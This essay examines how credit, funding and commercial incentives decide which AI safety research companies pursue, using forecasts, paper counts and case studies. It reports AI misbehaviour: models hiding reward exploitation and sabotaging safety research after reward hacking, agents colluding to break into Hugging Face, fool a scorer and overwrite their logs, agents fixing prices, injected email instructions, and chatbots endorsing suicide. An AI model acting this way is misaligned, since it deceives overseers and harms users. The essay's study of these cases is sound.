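A first success may also be wrong. Felipe Romero, in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022), objects that Strevens's defence implicitly relies on strong assumptions about how often other researchers get the same result when they repeat a study. When a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies in a project reported in 2015, only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result. Researchers who do this checking get little credit under the priority rule. For a safety method, checking could matter more than the original paper, because a company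 that trusts a faulty test may release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

Real researchers also know much less than Kitcher's chemists, who can estimate each method's chances and see how many people are using it. Michael Weisberg says in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of his research, that he and Ryan Muldoon have criticised both Kitcher's model and Strevens's. His own approach treats research as an unknown landscape that scientists have to explore. An area may be empty because it is worthless, or because nobody has explored far enough to learn its value.

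Kitcher also assumes that his chemists can recognise a correct answer. In AI safety, nobody can yet do that for a method of aligning systems far more capable than today's, so credit has to go to something else.

### Searching under the streetlight

John Wentworth, who posts on LessWrong as johnswentworth, claims that most alignment researchers choose problems that are easy over problems that might decide whether humanity survives. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post from December 2024, he compares them to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

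His main explanation is about who stays in the field. Two graduates, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal knowledge that its answers leave out. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises that she has made no progress, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate and produces something small but tangible. He feels that he is making progress and his funders can easily see results, so he continues, although the funders find it very hard to tell whether his work makes anyone safer. Over many grants, the field fills with people like Bob.

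Wentworth also describes a newcomer, Carol, who notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, leaving them unable to detect or correct the failure. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Later she finds reasons for the choice, or never thinks about it because her friends treat her work as useful. Companies can select ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build AI quickly and needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt the theory most compatible with speed.

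The chemist example shows how much harm this could do. Suppose the chemists can no longer tell a correct structure from a wrong one, so they give credit for impressive papers instead. X-rays have up to a 90% chance of producing such a paper, and model-building has up to 10%. Extra people improve a method's chance at the same rate as in the original example, and everyone using that method shares the credit equally. With all 20 on X-rays, each has a 4.5% chance of credit. Anyone who switched to model-building would have a 2.6% chance, so nobody switches. The chance of finding the structure drops back to 50% solely because credit is given differently.

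This makes Wentworth's mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that alignment researchers are working on the wrong things. He says the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but in his post he assumes they aren't and links to arguments elsewhere. The claim that researchers are working on the wrong things therefore depends mostly on those arguments.

Several people who replied disputed his picture of the field. One doubted that researchers flinch as Carol does, because colleagues admire anyone who points out an important new difficulty. This commenter also thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the main problem. But another commenter had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years and found that the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable things. Neither sample is random, and both commenters were judging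 which work matters, which is the point in dispute.

A more general reply is that progress and feedback are good reasons to choose a problem. Suppose solving a hard problem would do ten times as much good as solving an easy one, but a researcher has a 1% chance of solving the hard one and a 20% chance of solving the easy one. Working on the easy problem then has twice the expected benefit. Feedback also shows people when they are wrong, and without it they might continue for years. In March 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that a popular technique for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts did worse than a much simpler one at spotting harmful requests, and the team cut back its work on the popular technique.

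One critic compared Wentworth to the language researchers who used to insist that neural networks were learning only the surface of language and making no progress on its essence. The networks improved anyway, and the field might similarly reach the hard parts of alignment by solving easier ones and working outwards. A participant more sympathetic to Wentworth accepted that this would succeed eventually, but expected AI companies to build dangerous systems long before then.

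So tractability is a good reason to choose a project only if the project has some value. If it does nothing to reduce severe risks, a 20% chance of finishing it is worth no more than a 1% chance. A researcher who says her project will be part of a larger solution should be able to say roughly what the other parts are and why they would need hers. Many useful projects could pass this test, including some of Bob's.

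Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD graduate and let them form a community largely separate from the existing one. He says such people tend to immediately see ways to approach the hard problems, but his evidence is his own experience. A separate community would also still need a way to decide who deserved credit. If its members couldn't recognise a solution either, they might reward elegant mathematics instead.

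### Five reasons why interpretability is popular

Interpretability is a good place to test these ideas because it has grown so fast. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Nanda, said that its most popular branch, which tries to work out the mechanisms inside a model, had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, by the LessWrong writer plex, offers a commercial explanation. At its peak, the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget. A friend of plex's explained the spending by pointing out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Scientists could feel they were exploring space while they helped to build missiles. Similarly, plex suggested, interpretability researchers may believe they are doing pure safety work while building tools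 that companies will use to find inefficiencies in their models and make them more capable.

The history is less certain than the analogy with Apollo requires. One reply noted that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles and a similar amount on spacecraft, which are of little use for delivering warheads. NASA also tended to adapt military rockets, instead of the armed forces adapting NASA's. But the claim about AI could be true even if the claim about Apollo is not, and the replies also included four other explanations for the field's growth. Asking what evidence would support each one makes them easier to tell apart.

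| Why people might do interpretability | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|
| Companies use it to improve capabilities | Companies change how they build models because of its findings |
| It offers clean projects | Newcomers finish projects in months and leave when progress stalls |
| Machine learning researchers respect it | Academics with no interest in catastrophes take it up |
| It teaches transferable skills | Many of its researchers later take ordinary engineering jobs |
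| Companies hire for it | Applications rise and fall with the number of junior posts |

One commenter thought that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major improvement in capabilities that would not have happened otherwise, and that companies would much prefer RLHF if they simply wanted profitable safety work. plex had cited researchers who used interpretability tests to help design Hyena, an alternative to the standard way language models process long texts, but the commenter did not think a paper announcing a new technique was evidence that the technique was good. The commenter still thought interpretability would probably start to help with capabilities as it improved.

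The same commenter preferred a simpler explanation, that interpretability lets people do well-defined projects and find out quickly whether they have worked, while most research that might help to align very capable systems is miserable to do. This is the streetlight effect Wentworth described, and it requires no commercial pressure.

**Appeal to machine learning researchers.** Another participant, who had talked to many people joining the field, said that academics find interpretability less weird than most alignment research. Company managers can also judge it with their existing skills, which they can't do with philosophical work about future minds. But respect for interpretability is uneven. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that he and his colleagues were used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal, even as their successes multiplied.

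**Transferable skills.** Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, emphasised that a young researcher who studies the inside of a language model also learns ordinary machine learning engineering, and can later take a very well-paid job that has nothing to do with safety. That makes this research a less risky choice than spending two years on an idea that only a dozen people understand. Someone else wondered whether the cause ran the other way, and people who already liked engineering chose the kind of safety research that used it.

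**Company hiring.** A related suggestion was that companies support internships and junior posts in interpretability because they know how to assess the work and hope some recruits will move to capabilities. Another commenter found this plausible for junior hiring at Anthropic but doubted that anyone at Google DeepMind hired interpretability researchers with that plan. The same commenter guessed that AI companies fund less than half of their safety work that is ostensibly about preventing an AI takeover for directly commercial reasons.

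The participants argued mainly from what they had seen and heard, so the debate cannot show how much each explanation contributes. plex later stood by the main claim but acknowledged that commenters had found other reasons, including training for ordinary jobs and how easily companies can evaluate the work.

The reason interpretability is popular still matters to anyone deciding whether to work on it. If it is popular because it makes products better, companies will keep paying for it and may use the results for their own ends. If it is popular because it teaches marketable skills, plenty of people will apply for junior posts even in years when no company makes money from it, and one more beginner will mostly displace another. If people choose it because they can make progress there, its popularity is partly a sign that the work is worth doing.

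### Benefits that nobody can trace

The dispute about capabilities also revealed a kind of work that neither money nor credit rewards well. One commenter objected that Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, had shaped how many people think about neural networks, and so had probably improved capabilities research even if nobody could name the improvement. He compared Olah's influence to that of *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a favourite textbook among leading machine learning researchers, which must have helped the field although no particular advance depends on it.

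The reply was that a benefit like this cannot explain why companies would fund interpretability. A large benefit spread thinly over many people is hard to attribute to anyone, so organisations that follow incentives tend to neglect it. The people who produce it mostly do so because they care about the work.

Low appropriability stops a company from keeping the financial value of its research, and some useful work also earns little credit. A scientist who gives away a famous theorem makes no money from it but is still credited. Someone whose clear explanation saves 10,000 researchers two hours each has saved about ten years of full-time work, but perhaps nobody will cite her, because they did not use a result of hers. The priority rule makes this worse, because it rewards being the first to discover something, which she was not.

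*Distill*, an online journal that Olah helped found, shows how fragile such work can be. It launched in 2017 to publish unusually clear, interactive explanations of machine learning, and it brought early interpretability research much of its audience. In 2021 its volunteer editors stopped publishing, citing burnout as a reason. Olah co-founded Anthropic and is one of the best-known people in the field, so people who explain research do sometimes get credit, but volunteers who edit other people's articles are less likely to.

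A farsighted company could pay for diffuse benefits anyway. One participant pointed out that successful companies often spend heavily on training and culture long before the spending brings any benefit. But another thought that even the best leaders are that farsighted about only one or two things, and that local incentives determine the rest. Safety work with diffuse benefits might include textbooks, shared software, careful reviews of other people's papers and supervision of beginners. Since the effects of such work are hard to measure, an outside funder will have to rely on judgement and may pay for some that helps nobody.

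### Who pays for interpretability in 2026

When plex wrote, it was reasonable to doubt that interpretability was a good commercial investment. Investors have since put large sums into it. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools and research, announced that it had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. Its backers include Anthropic, which has its own interpretability team.

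In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for at least four times that valuation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke to the start-up several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Seyfferth's (2026) *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire* also attributes the price to The Information, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

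A price that OpenAI only considered is weak evidence of what interpretability earns, since it could include the value of hiring scarce researchers or keeping them from a competitor. The timing is more informative, because OpenAI became interested when its own systems did something costly that it could not explain. This suggests a demand for diagnosis that few people in the 2024 debate had considered.

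Customers outside the leading AI companies want more modest things. The Japanese internet company Rakuten has used Goodfire's methods to detect personal information in messages to its AI agents. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, worked with Goodfire to find out which signals its model used to detect Alzheimer's disease in blood samples, hoping doctors could use those signals too. Each customer has an existing model and a question whose answer it can use soon.

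In its announcement, Goodfire says it aims to use interpretability to design models, not only to inspect them. If it succeeds, plex will have been right that the tools would help companies build better products, though perhaps wrong that this was why researchers had flocked to the field. Some of the same tools might also reveal a model's hidden intentions, but that will depend on how far a company looks after fixing the fault its customers noticed.

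Customers have much less reason to buy work that pays off only for systems that do not yet exist, or that helps everyone equally. Non-profits have done a good deal of this work on grants. The Alignment Research Center works on the mathematics of explaining a neural network's behaviour, partly to help predict failures too rare to show up in testing. Timaeus studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. Neuronpedia publishes a free library of findings about what happens inside open models. A company might use any of these, but it would have trouble charging for them, and an early theoretical result could take years to help with a commercial model.

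Commercial success in interpretability also affects non-profits. Students who hear that a start-up might sell for $5 billion will want to learn interpretability, so non-profits will get more applicants. But their most experienced researchers will also get better offers elsewhere, and a donor who wants to keep those researchers working on theory may have to pay considerably more for the same work.

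## Judging in advance which safety work companies will do

A donor who pays researchers to keep working on theory is betting that companies won't fund that theory themselves. Research takes years, so she has to guess both what companies want today and what they will want when it is finished. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers published three area-by-area assessments that she could have used, and enough time has passed to check parts of each.

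### Critch's scores for neglect

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gave ten areas of AI research scores out of ten for neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030. Unusually, he measured neglect by comparing an area's technical progress with how much he thought it needed, so even a fashionable area could score highly. He still thought that attention helps to predict progress, because it brings people in. He also scored each area on how much humanity's chances of survival would benefit from more work in it, and he called all the scores entirely subjective.

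| Area | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) | Help to survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (teaching AI systems what people want) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robustness to changing conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several systems together by trial and error) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
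| Agent foundations (the mathematics of agents and their decisions) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Critch forecast 2030 mostly by asking who would profit. Advertisers need to know what people like, so he expected preference learning to do well. He thought interpretability would become a bottleneck in product development and that companies would then pay for it. Nobody was selling anything based on agent foundations. He estimated that about half of the world's progress on it came from the small staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he didn't expect universities to do much more.

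He expected work on side effects to remain fairly neglected because courts find it harder to punish harm when several parties are responsible. A company has reason to prevent accidents that people can blame on it alone, but less reason to act when its systems cause harm together with other parties' systems.

Critch was right that companies would put effort into preference learning. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after his forecast, and 39% of the safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected were about improving human feedback. The area may still need more progress, because people can't reliably rate an answer they don't understand. Critch scored it at zero because he thought the world needed little more from it. He expected companies to use it mainly to sell products and advertisements, and he worried that it would bring powerful systems into use before governments had agreed on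 treaties to govern them. Someone more worried about deceptive models could accept his forecast and still consider the area badly neglected.

For agent foundations, expecting even a slow improvement from 8 to 7 may have been optimistic. Delaney and colleagues noted in 2024 that MIRI had moved away from the subject because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

Critch forecast that multi-agent reinforcement learning would not be at all neglected by 2030, because he expected it to keep growing in popularity as a source of training exercises for AI systems. He gave it only 2 for helping humanity survive, since he thought companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines that might endanger people. He thought the most helpful projects were on a narrower problem, getting systems that rivals had trained separately to cooperate. A donor who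 saw only the forecast of no neglect might have misread it to mean that other people would take care of this narrower problem too.

Critch gave robustness research 1 out of 10 for helping humanity survive, partly because he thought companies wait to release a product until it is reliable enough. Better research would therefore bring the release forward without making the released product more reliable. Christiano disagreed in the comments on Critch's post because he thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

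Suppose a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 100, and each score rises by one point a month. A system that starts with 50 for reliability and 30 for speed comes out after ten months, with 60 for reliability. If outside research adds 10 points for reliability at the start, the system comes out after five months, with 65. Half of the improvement reaches users, and the rest only brings the release forward.

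Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. That may be true of self-driving cars. But companies released chatbots that regularly made things up, because people found them useful anyway, and this fits Christiano's account better.

### Hendrycks and Woodside's two questions

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks, director of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside rated twelve areas from one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They also asked whether general progress in AI would help solve the problem in each area, and whether solving it would make AI systems more capable in general.

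Two questions meant to help researchers avoid safety work that speeds up AI also help predict what companies will do. The first is whether general progress will solve the problem. If so, companies will solve it while pursuing something else. The second is whether solving the problem makes models more capable. If so, companies have a commercial reason to work on it directly. A problem for which both answers are no is more likely to need outside money.

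| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Does general progress help? | Does solving it add capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness (avoiding more power than a task needs) | 3 | 3 | 2 | No, it probably makes the problem worse | No, it restricts what a model can do |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | Little evidence that it does | Little, if researchers keep honesty separate from accuracy |
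| Transparency (including interpretability) | 3 | 1 | 1 | No, models have become more opaque | Not so far |
| AI for defending computer systems | 2 | 3 | 3 | Yes | Little |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | Perhaps, through long-term planning | Some methods do |

Honest AI shows why the definition of an area matters. Hendrycks and Woodside call a model honest if it outputs only what it holds to be true. A truthful model must also be correct, so a model can become more truthful just by learning more facts. Companies will work on accuracy because customers want correct answers, but that work may do nothing about a model that has learned the correct answer and outputs a false one.

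Companies are least likely to work on power-averseness. Hendrycks and Woodside asked which army would want a model that limits its own power unless its rivals' models did the same. A company that sells agents to manage supply chains has a similar problem, since its customers want agents that plan ahead and pursue a goal persistently.

Hendrycks and Woodside's predictions have a mixed record. They expected honesty to become less neglected soon, because machine learning researchers would readily see the point of it. But only three of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, up to July 2024, were mainly about honesty. Companies may have done more without publishing it, because a method that makes answers more dependable is worth hiding from competitors. Hendrycks and Woodside also thought findings from transparency research had not helped anyone improve a model. Investors now put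 large sums into interpretability partly because they expect it to start helping with this.

Hendrycks and Woodside disagree with Critch about interpretability mainly because they define neglect differently. Critch scored it 6 out of 10 for neglect in 2020, whereas Hendrycks and Woodside gave it their lowest neglect rating two years later. They were looking at money and people, and the US defence research agency DARPA alone had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject. But they also said the field had repeatedly missed its own goals. By Critch's definition, an area with a lot of money and little progress is still neglected. A donor deciding whether a field needs more money should look at both its resources and its progress.

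### Eighty papers and three incentives

Delaney and colleagues came closest to a direct forecast of company behaviour. They drew their eleven areas from existing research agendas and experts' advice, put each paper in the area that fitted it best, and judged how strongly usefulness, reputation and regulation would motivate companies to work on each area.

| Area | Share of papers | What they expected from companies |
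|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 39% | Continued work, mainly on methods close to use |
| Interpretability | 24% | Continued work |
| Honest AI | 4% | Somewhat more, if early results are promising |
| AI control | 0% | More, if outsiders show that it works |
| Safety by design | 3% | Little incentive |
| Model organisms | 1% | Little incentive |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | Little incentive, despite growing relevance |

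The last three rows are the areas that they thought might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, donors or universities.

Delaney and colleagues thought model organisms could alarm the public and give regulators evidence for new rules. The models are also simpler than commercial ones, so studying them would teach a company little about improving its products. Delaney and colleagues made one exception for Anthropic, which had pioneered this research and might continue it even against its commercial interests.

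Safety by design means building AI so that people have strong reasons to expect it to be safe, instead of relying on tests of the finished system to find every problem. Some researchers want mathematical proofs that a system's risk is below a chosen limit. Others want to model AI on the human brain. Most of these ideas would replace deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, which works by adjusting a large network to fit data. Companies have little reason to switch while deep learning still works well and the alternatives barely exist.

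Multi-agent safety is about preventing harm from interactions between AI systems. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another in ways nobody had predicted and helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. AI systems could also collude, for instance when one is supposed to check another's work. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would want their agents to cooperate well, since customers would find that useful. But they expected pressure from the public and regulators to be weaker because blame is hard to divide between developers.

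The paper counts miss some of the companies' research. Companies keep some work secret, especially on robustness, because publishing a defence can help attackers get round it. The search also missed relevant work by DeepMind, including a set of tests for cooperation called Melting Pot, because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords. The 0% figure for multi-agent safety therefore does not show that companies did no work on it.

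Leaving out company values is a bigger problem for the forecast. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic. If reputation, regulation and usefulness had been the main reasons for that work, Anthropic's rivals should have published more of it, since they faced similar incentives. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic's values and history might explain the difference.

### Model organisms and safety by design since 2024

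Companies have done more with model organisms than the forecast suggested. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, but the fourth failed because it could only talk to the model and couldn't examine its inner workings or training data.

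The exception that Delaney and colleagues made covers Anthropic's interest but not OpenAI's. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on wrong answers in narrow subjects, such as health advice, and the models began to misbehave in unrelated ways. They found patterns of internal activity that controlled much of this behaviour, and they corrected the behaviour with a few hundred examples of good answers.

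A third paper suggests why the forecast was too pessimistic. Companies train coding agents by rewarding them for passing tests, and an agent can pass by tampering with the tests instead of writing a working program. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model some ways to cheat and then trained it on the company's real coding tasks. It learned to cheat on them, and also began to fake good behaviour and sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but it no longer developed the other misbehaviour.

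Companies that sell coding agents have a commercial interest in that result, because customers get angry when an agent fakes its tests. Delaney and colleagues had assumed that model organisms would teach companies little about their products. That is a fair assumption for faults that only a much more advanced model could have, but not for faults that customers already complain about. The three papers show that two of the leading companies were willing to publish this kind of work, though not how much of it companies do overall.

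The forecast for safety by design looks better. The best-known efforts are outside the three companies. Delaney and colleagues had already pointed to a British government research agency's £59 million in funding for AI with mathematical safety guarantees. In June 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI systems that understand the world without pursuing goals of their own.

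Companies have worked on a small part of the problem, one that affects customers directly. An AI agent that reads email can encounter hidden instructions, such as an order to forward private files to a stranger. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, put a protective layer around the model. The layer sets the plan from the user's request alone, so text in an email cannot change it. This guarantees protection against some attacks, but the model inside is an ordinary one. Outsiders cannot know whether a company is privately looking for a replacement for deep learning.

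### The Hugging Face break-in

Google DeepMind remained interested in multi-agent safety. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues at the company argued that very general abilities might first appear in a group of cooperating agents, none of which has those abilities alone. They proposed confining such agents to controlled markets with auditable records. At OpenAI, multi-agent safety became urgent for a more practical reason.

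In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack.

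Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026) reports the investigators' finding that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how to fool an automated scorer. The agents had already worked out how to find the answer to any question in the test, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would check whether they had got their answers honestly. Some agents offered to end their own runs early for the benefit of the group. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

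OpenAI then announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. It also let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine what had happened, though no law required it to. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The incident also drew a response at Anthropic, where Ethan Perez, the head of the alignment team, wrote that companies should "act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us".

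The break-in was a multi-agent failure, but all the agents belonged to OpenAI, so it was clear who was to blame. Delaney and colleagues had been pessimistic because blame for multi-agent failures can be hard to assign. OpenAI now has strong reasons to watch how its own agents behave in groups. It has gained much less reason to study how they interact with Google's, because blame for that kind of failure is as hard to assign as it was in 2024. Delaney and colleagues treated both problems as one area, but companies have quite different incentives to work on them.

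### Whether the forecast was wrong or the incentive moved

If a company starts doing safety work that a forecaster thought it had no reason to do, the forecaster may have misjudged its incentives, or they may have changed since. The order of events helps to distinguish these explanations. Anthropic was building model organisms before any costly failure made them commercially attractive, so either its values mattered or the incentive was stronger than outsiders realised. OpenAI announced its changes to testing and monitoring after its agents had attacked another company, so the incentive to work on the safety of groups of agents inside one company probably changed. Delaney and colleagues partly anticipated this when they wrote that multi-agent safety would become more relevant as companies built systems that act on their own.

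Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has pointed out that such changes are more likely if AI improves gradually. A weak system that deceives people will do it clumsily and get caught. Its developer loses customers or gets bad publicity, which gives it a reason to fix the fault before a more dangerous system has it. If AI jumped from harmless chatbots to systems that could overpower their developers, the first damaging failure might come too late for anyone to learn from it.

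This kind of correction has worked for chatbots that talk to people in distress. Families sued AI companies after relatives who had confided in chatbots took their own lives. Platformer reports that Transluce, an independent group that evaluates AI, later ran a study with 690,853 simulated users in distress. Older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explicitly endorsed suicide in 2–3% of cases, but the current ones never did. OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged users' delusions in 82% of conversations, compared with about 6% for a recent OpenAI model. Platformer attributes the improvement to legal risk, saying that technology companies are more likely to fix their products when somebody might sue them.

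The rule has exceptions, because companies respond differently even to a strong incentive. In the same study, Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, still reinforced delusions in 36% of conversations, although its developer could be sued as well.

Gradual progress helps only if people can see the failures, and those failures may become harder to see as models improve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face repeatedly tried to replace the records of their actions with evidence of honest work. They mostly failed, but more capable agents might succeed, leaving their developer with no scandal to respond to. METR's researchers also used an OpenAI model to help read thousands of pages of records, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

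There may not be much time to respond either. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, expected that within about six months leading agents would be able to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. This is one person's judgement, but research on detecting such an operation could easily take longer than six months.

Researchers can also change companies' incentives without waiting for an accident. Critch thought that technical work helps most when it prepares for "governance demands", his term for social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects. If a way to meet a demand is still ten years away, companies can call the demand unrealistic, and legislators may believe them. That excuse is much weaker once somebody has published a method that nearly works. A donor who funds research because companies don't want it may therefore help create a rule that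 gives companies a reason to use it.

Daniel Filan objected in a reply to Critch's post that rules often favour established companies over newcomers, or restrict useful activities that the rule-makers don't understand. So he wanted researchers to choose which demands to support. That is sensible, but they would need some political judgement as well as technical skill.

### Five questions to ask about a task

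The forecasts did best when they described a specific failure and the people it would hurt, and worst when they gave one verdict on a whole area. Someone trying to judge whether companies will do a piece of safety work could therefore start with the failure it is meant to prevent, and ask five questions:

1. **Who pays if it fails?** A company cares most about harm to itself and its customers, and less about harm to strangers.
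2. **Would they notice?** People can't complain about, or sue over, a failure they don't know about.
3. **Can anyone trace the blame?** If several companies' systems contributed, each can point to the others.
4. **Does the fix help sales?** Companies paid for human feedback because it made chatbots more useful.
5. **Will the work come in time?** A company may start only after the first failure, and some failures leave no second chance.

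A company can have a reason to act because failures cost it money or because the fix earns it money, but neither reason is enough if the work arrives too late. Failures that hurt other people cost the company money only if those people notice and can show who was responsible. If either condition is missing, most of the pressure on the company can disappear. Extra sales can make up for this, because a company will pay for a feature that customers want even if nobody would have blamed it for the fault.

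It is harder than it looks to judge whether customers would notice a safety problem, because each customer seldom sees rare failures. Critch calculated that if AI systems perform a million operations that fail independently, each operation must be at least 99.99994% safe for people to be 55% sure that none causes a disaster. A customer who ran an agent 1,000 times a year would probably be happy with 99.999%, since he would expect one failure in a century. But a million operations at that level would produce about ten failures.

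Multi-agent safety is a good test of the questions because the answers are almost opposite for two of its failures. In the first, a traveller's AI agent could try to book a room through a hotel's AI agent, with each waiting for the other to confirm, so that the traveller arrives to find no room. In the second, several hotels' agents could learn to keep prices high by matching one another's increases. Delaney and colleagues mention signs that much simpler software has already done something like this with fuel prices.

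| Question | The agents lose a booking | The agents keep prices high |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The traveller and the hotel | Every guest |
| Would they notice? | Yes, on arrival | Rarely, because they don't know what the price should be |
| Can anyone trace the blame? | Usually, from the two agents' records | With difficulty, because each agent only reacted to the others |
| Does the fix help sales? | Yes, because both sides want bookings to work | No, because the hotels earn less |
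| Will the work come in time? | Probably, because complaints arrive quickly | Perhaps not, because an investigation could take years |

Companies will fix the lost bookings without encouragement. In 2025 Google released Agent2Agent, a shared standard that lets agents from different developers exchange messages and tasks, and its rivals have similar reasons to make these exchanges dependable. Nobody in the hotel business has a comparable reason to stop agents from raising prices together. A developer whose agent didn't raise prices with the others might lose hotels as customers.

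So a donor interested in multi-agent safety should probably leave reliable booking to the companies and pay for research on collusion. She could fund tests that put agents from several developers into the same simulated market and measure whether prices rise above the competitive level. Those tests could also change the answers in the right-hand column. If a competition authority could use them to show that an agent had helped raise prices, the hotel and perhaps the developer would face fines, and both would want an agent that passed.

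Companies might hesitate to develop such tests together. Delaney and colleagues note that joint work on how different developers' systems interact could raise antitrust concerns, although the law often allows rivals to cooperate on standards that benefit the public. An outside group could avoid much of this problem by paying for ordinary access to each company's agents and running the tests itself.

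## What papers, staffing, money and benchmarks show

A donor would want to know whether somebody is already running tests of collusion between hotel agents before she pays for them. She can't see inside the companies, but she can count their papers and safety staff, look at where money goes, and check whether models do better on safety tests simply because they have become more capable. All four signs are easy to misread, often because "safety" covers both work she cares about and work she doesn't.

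### What companies publish about systems in use

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, far more than the 80 that Delaney and colleagues had collected. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "risk", then used an OpenAI model to remove false matches. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they split it among those institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper.

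Safety was the subject of about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% at the universities, so by this measure companies don't neglect it. But the companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched the whole collection for eight topics where they thought systems already in use posed high risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. None of the papers on how AI influences people's behaviour covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, although families were already suing one chatbot company over both.

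The topics look quite different from one another when each count is divided by the group's total output:

| Topic | Company papers | Share of company output | University papers | Share of university output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (such as invented facts and coding errors) | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Behaviour (such as flattery and persuasion) | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

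Companies gave accuracy twice the share that universities did, and gave misinformation about a third of the universities' share. We would expect this from their incentives. A customer who gets an invented fact may cancel his subscription, but one who uses a chatbot to write convincing spam is getting what he paid for, and the spam harms other people.

The counts are small, though, and the keyword search was crude. It counted any paper that mentioned finance, whether or not it was about risk, and only 18% of the finance papers were also safety papers. It would also miss a paper on flattery that never used a word such as "sycophancy". The gap between accuracy and misinformation is probably too large for such errors to explain, but the smaller differences may not be real.

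Universities also publish little on these topics, even though they have no product to protect. One reason is that companies hold the records of how people use their systems. Strauss and colleagues point out that these records could expose a company to lawsuits if they revealed bias or manipulation. They propose giving approved researchers protected access, with legal immunity for companies that provide it. If they are right, a donor who pays more academics to study deployed systems may get disappointing results, because the academics will still lack the records.

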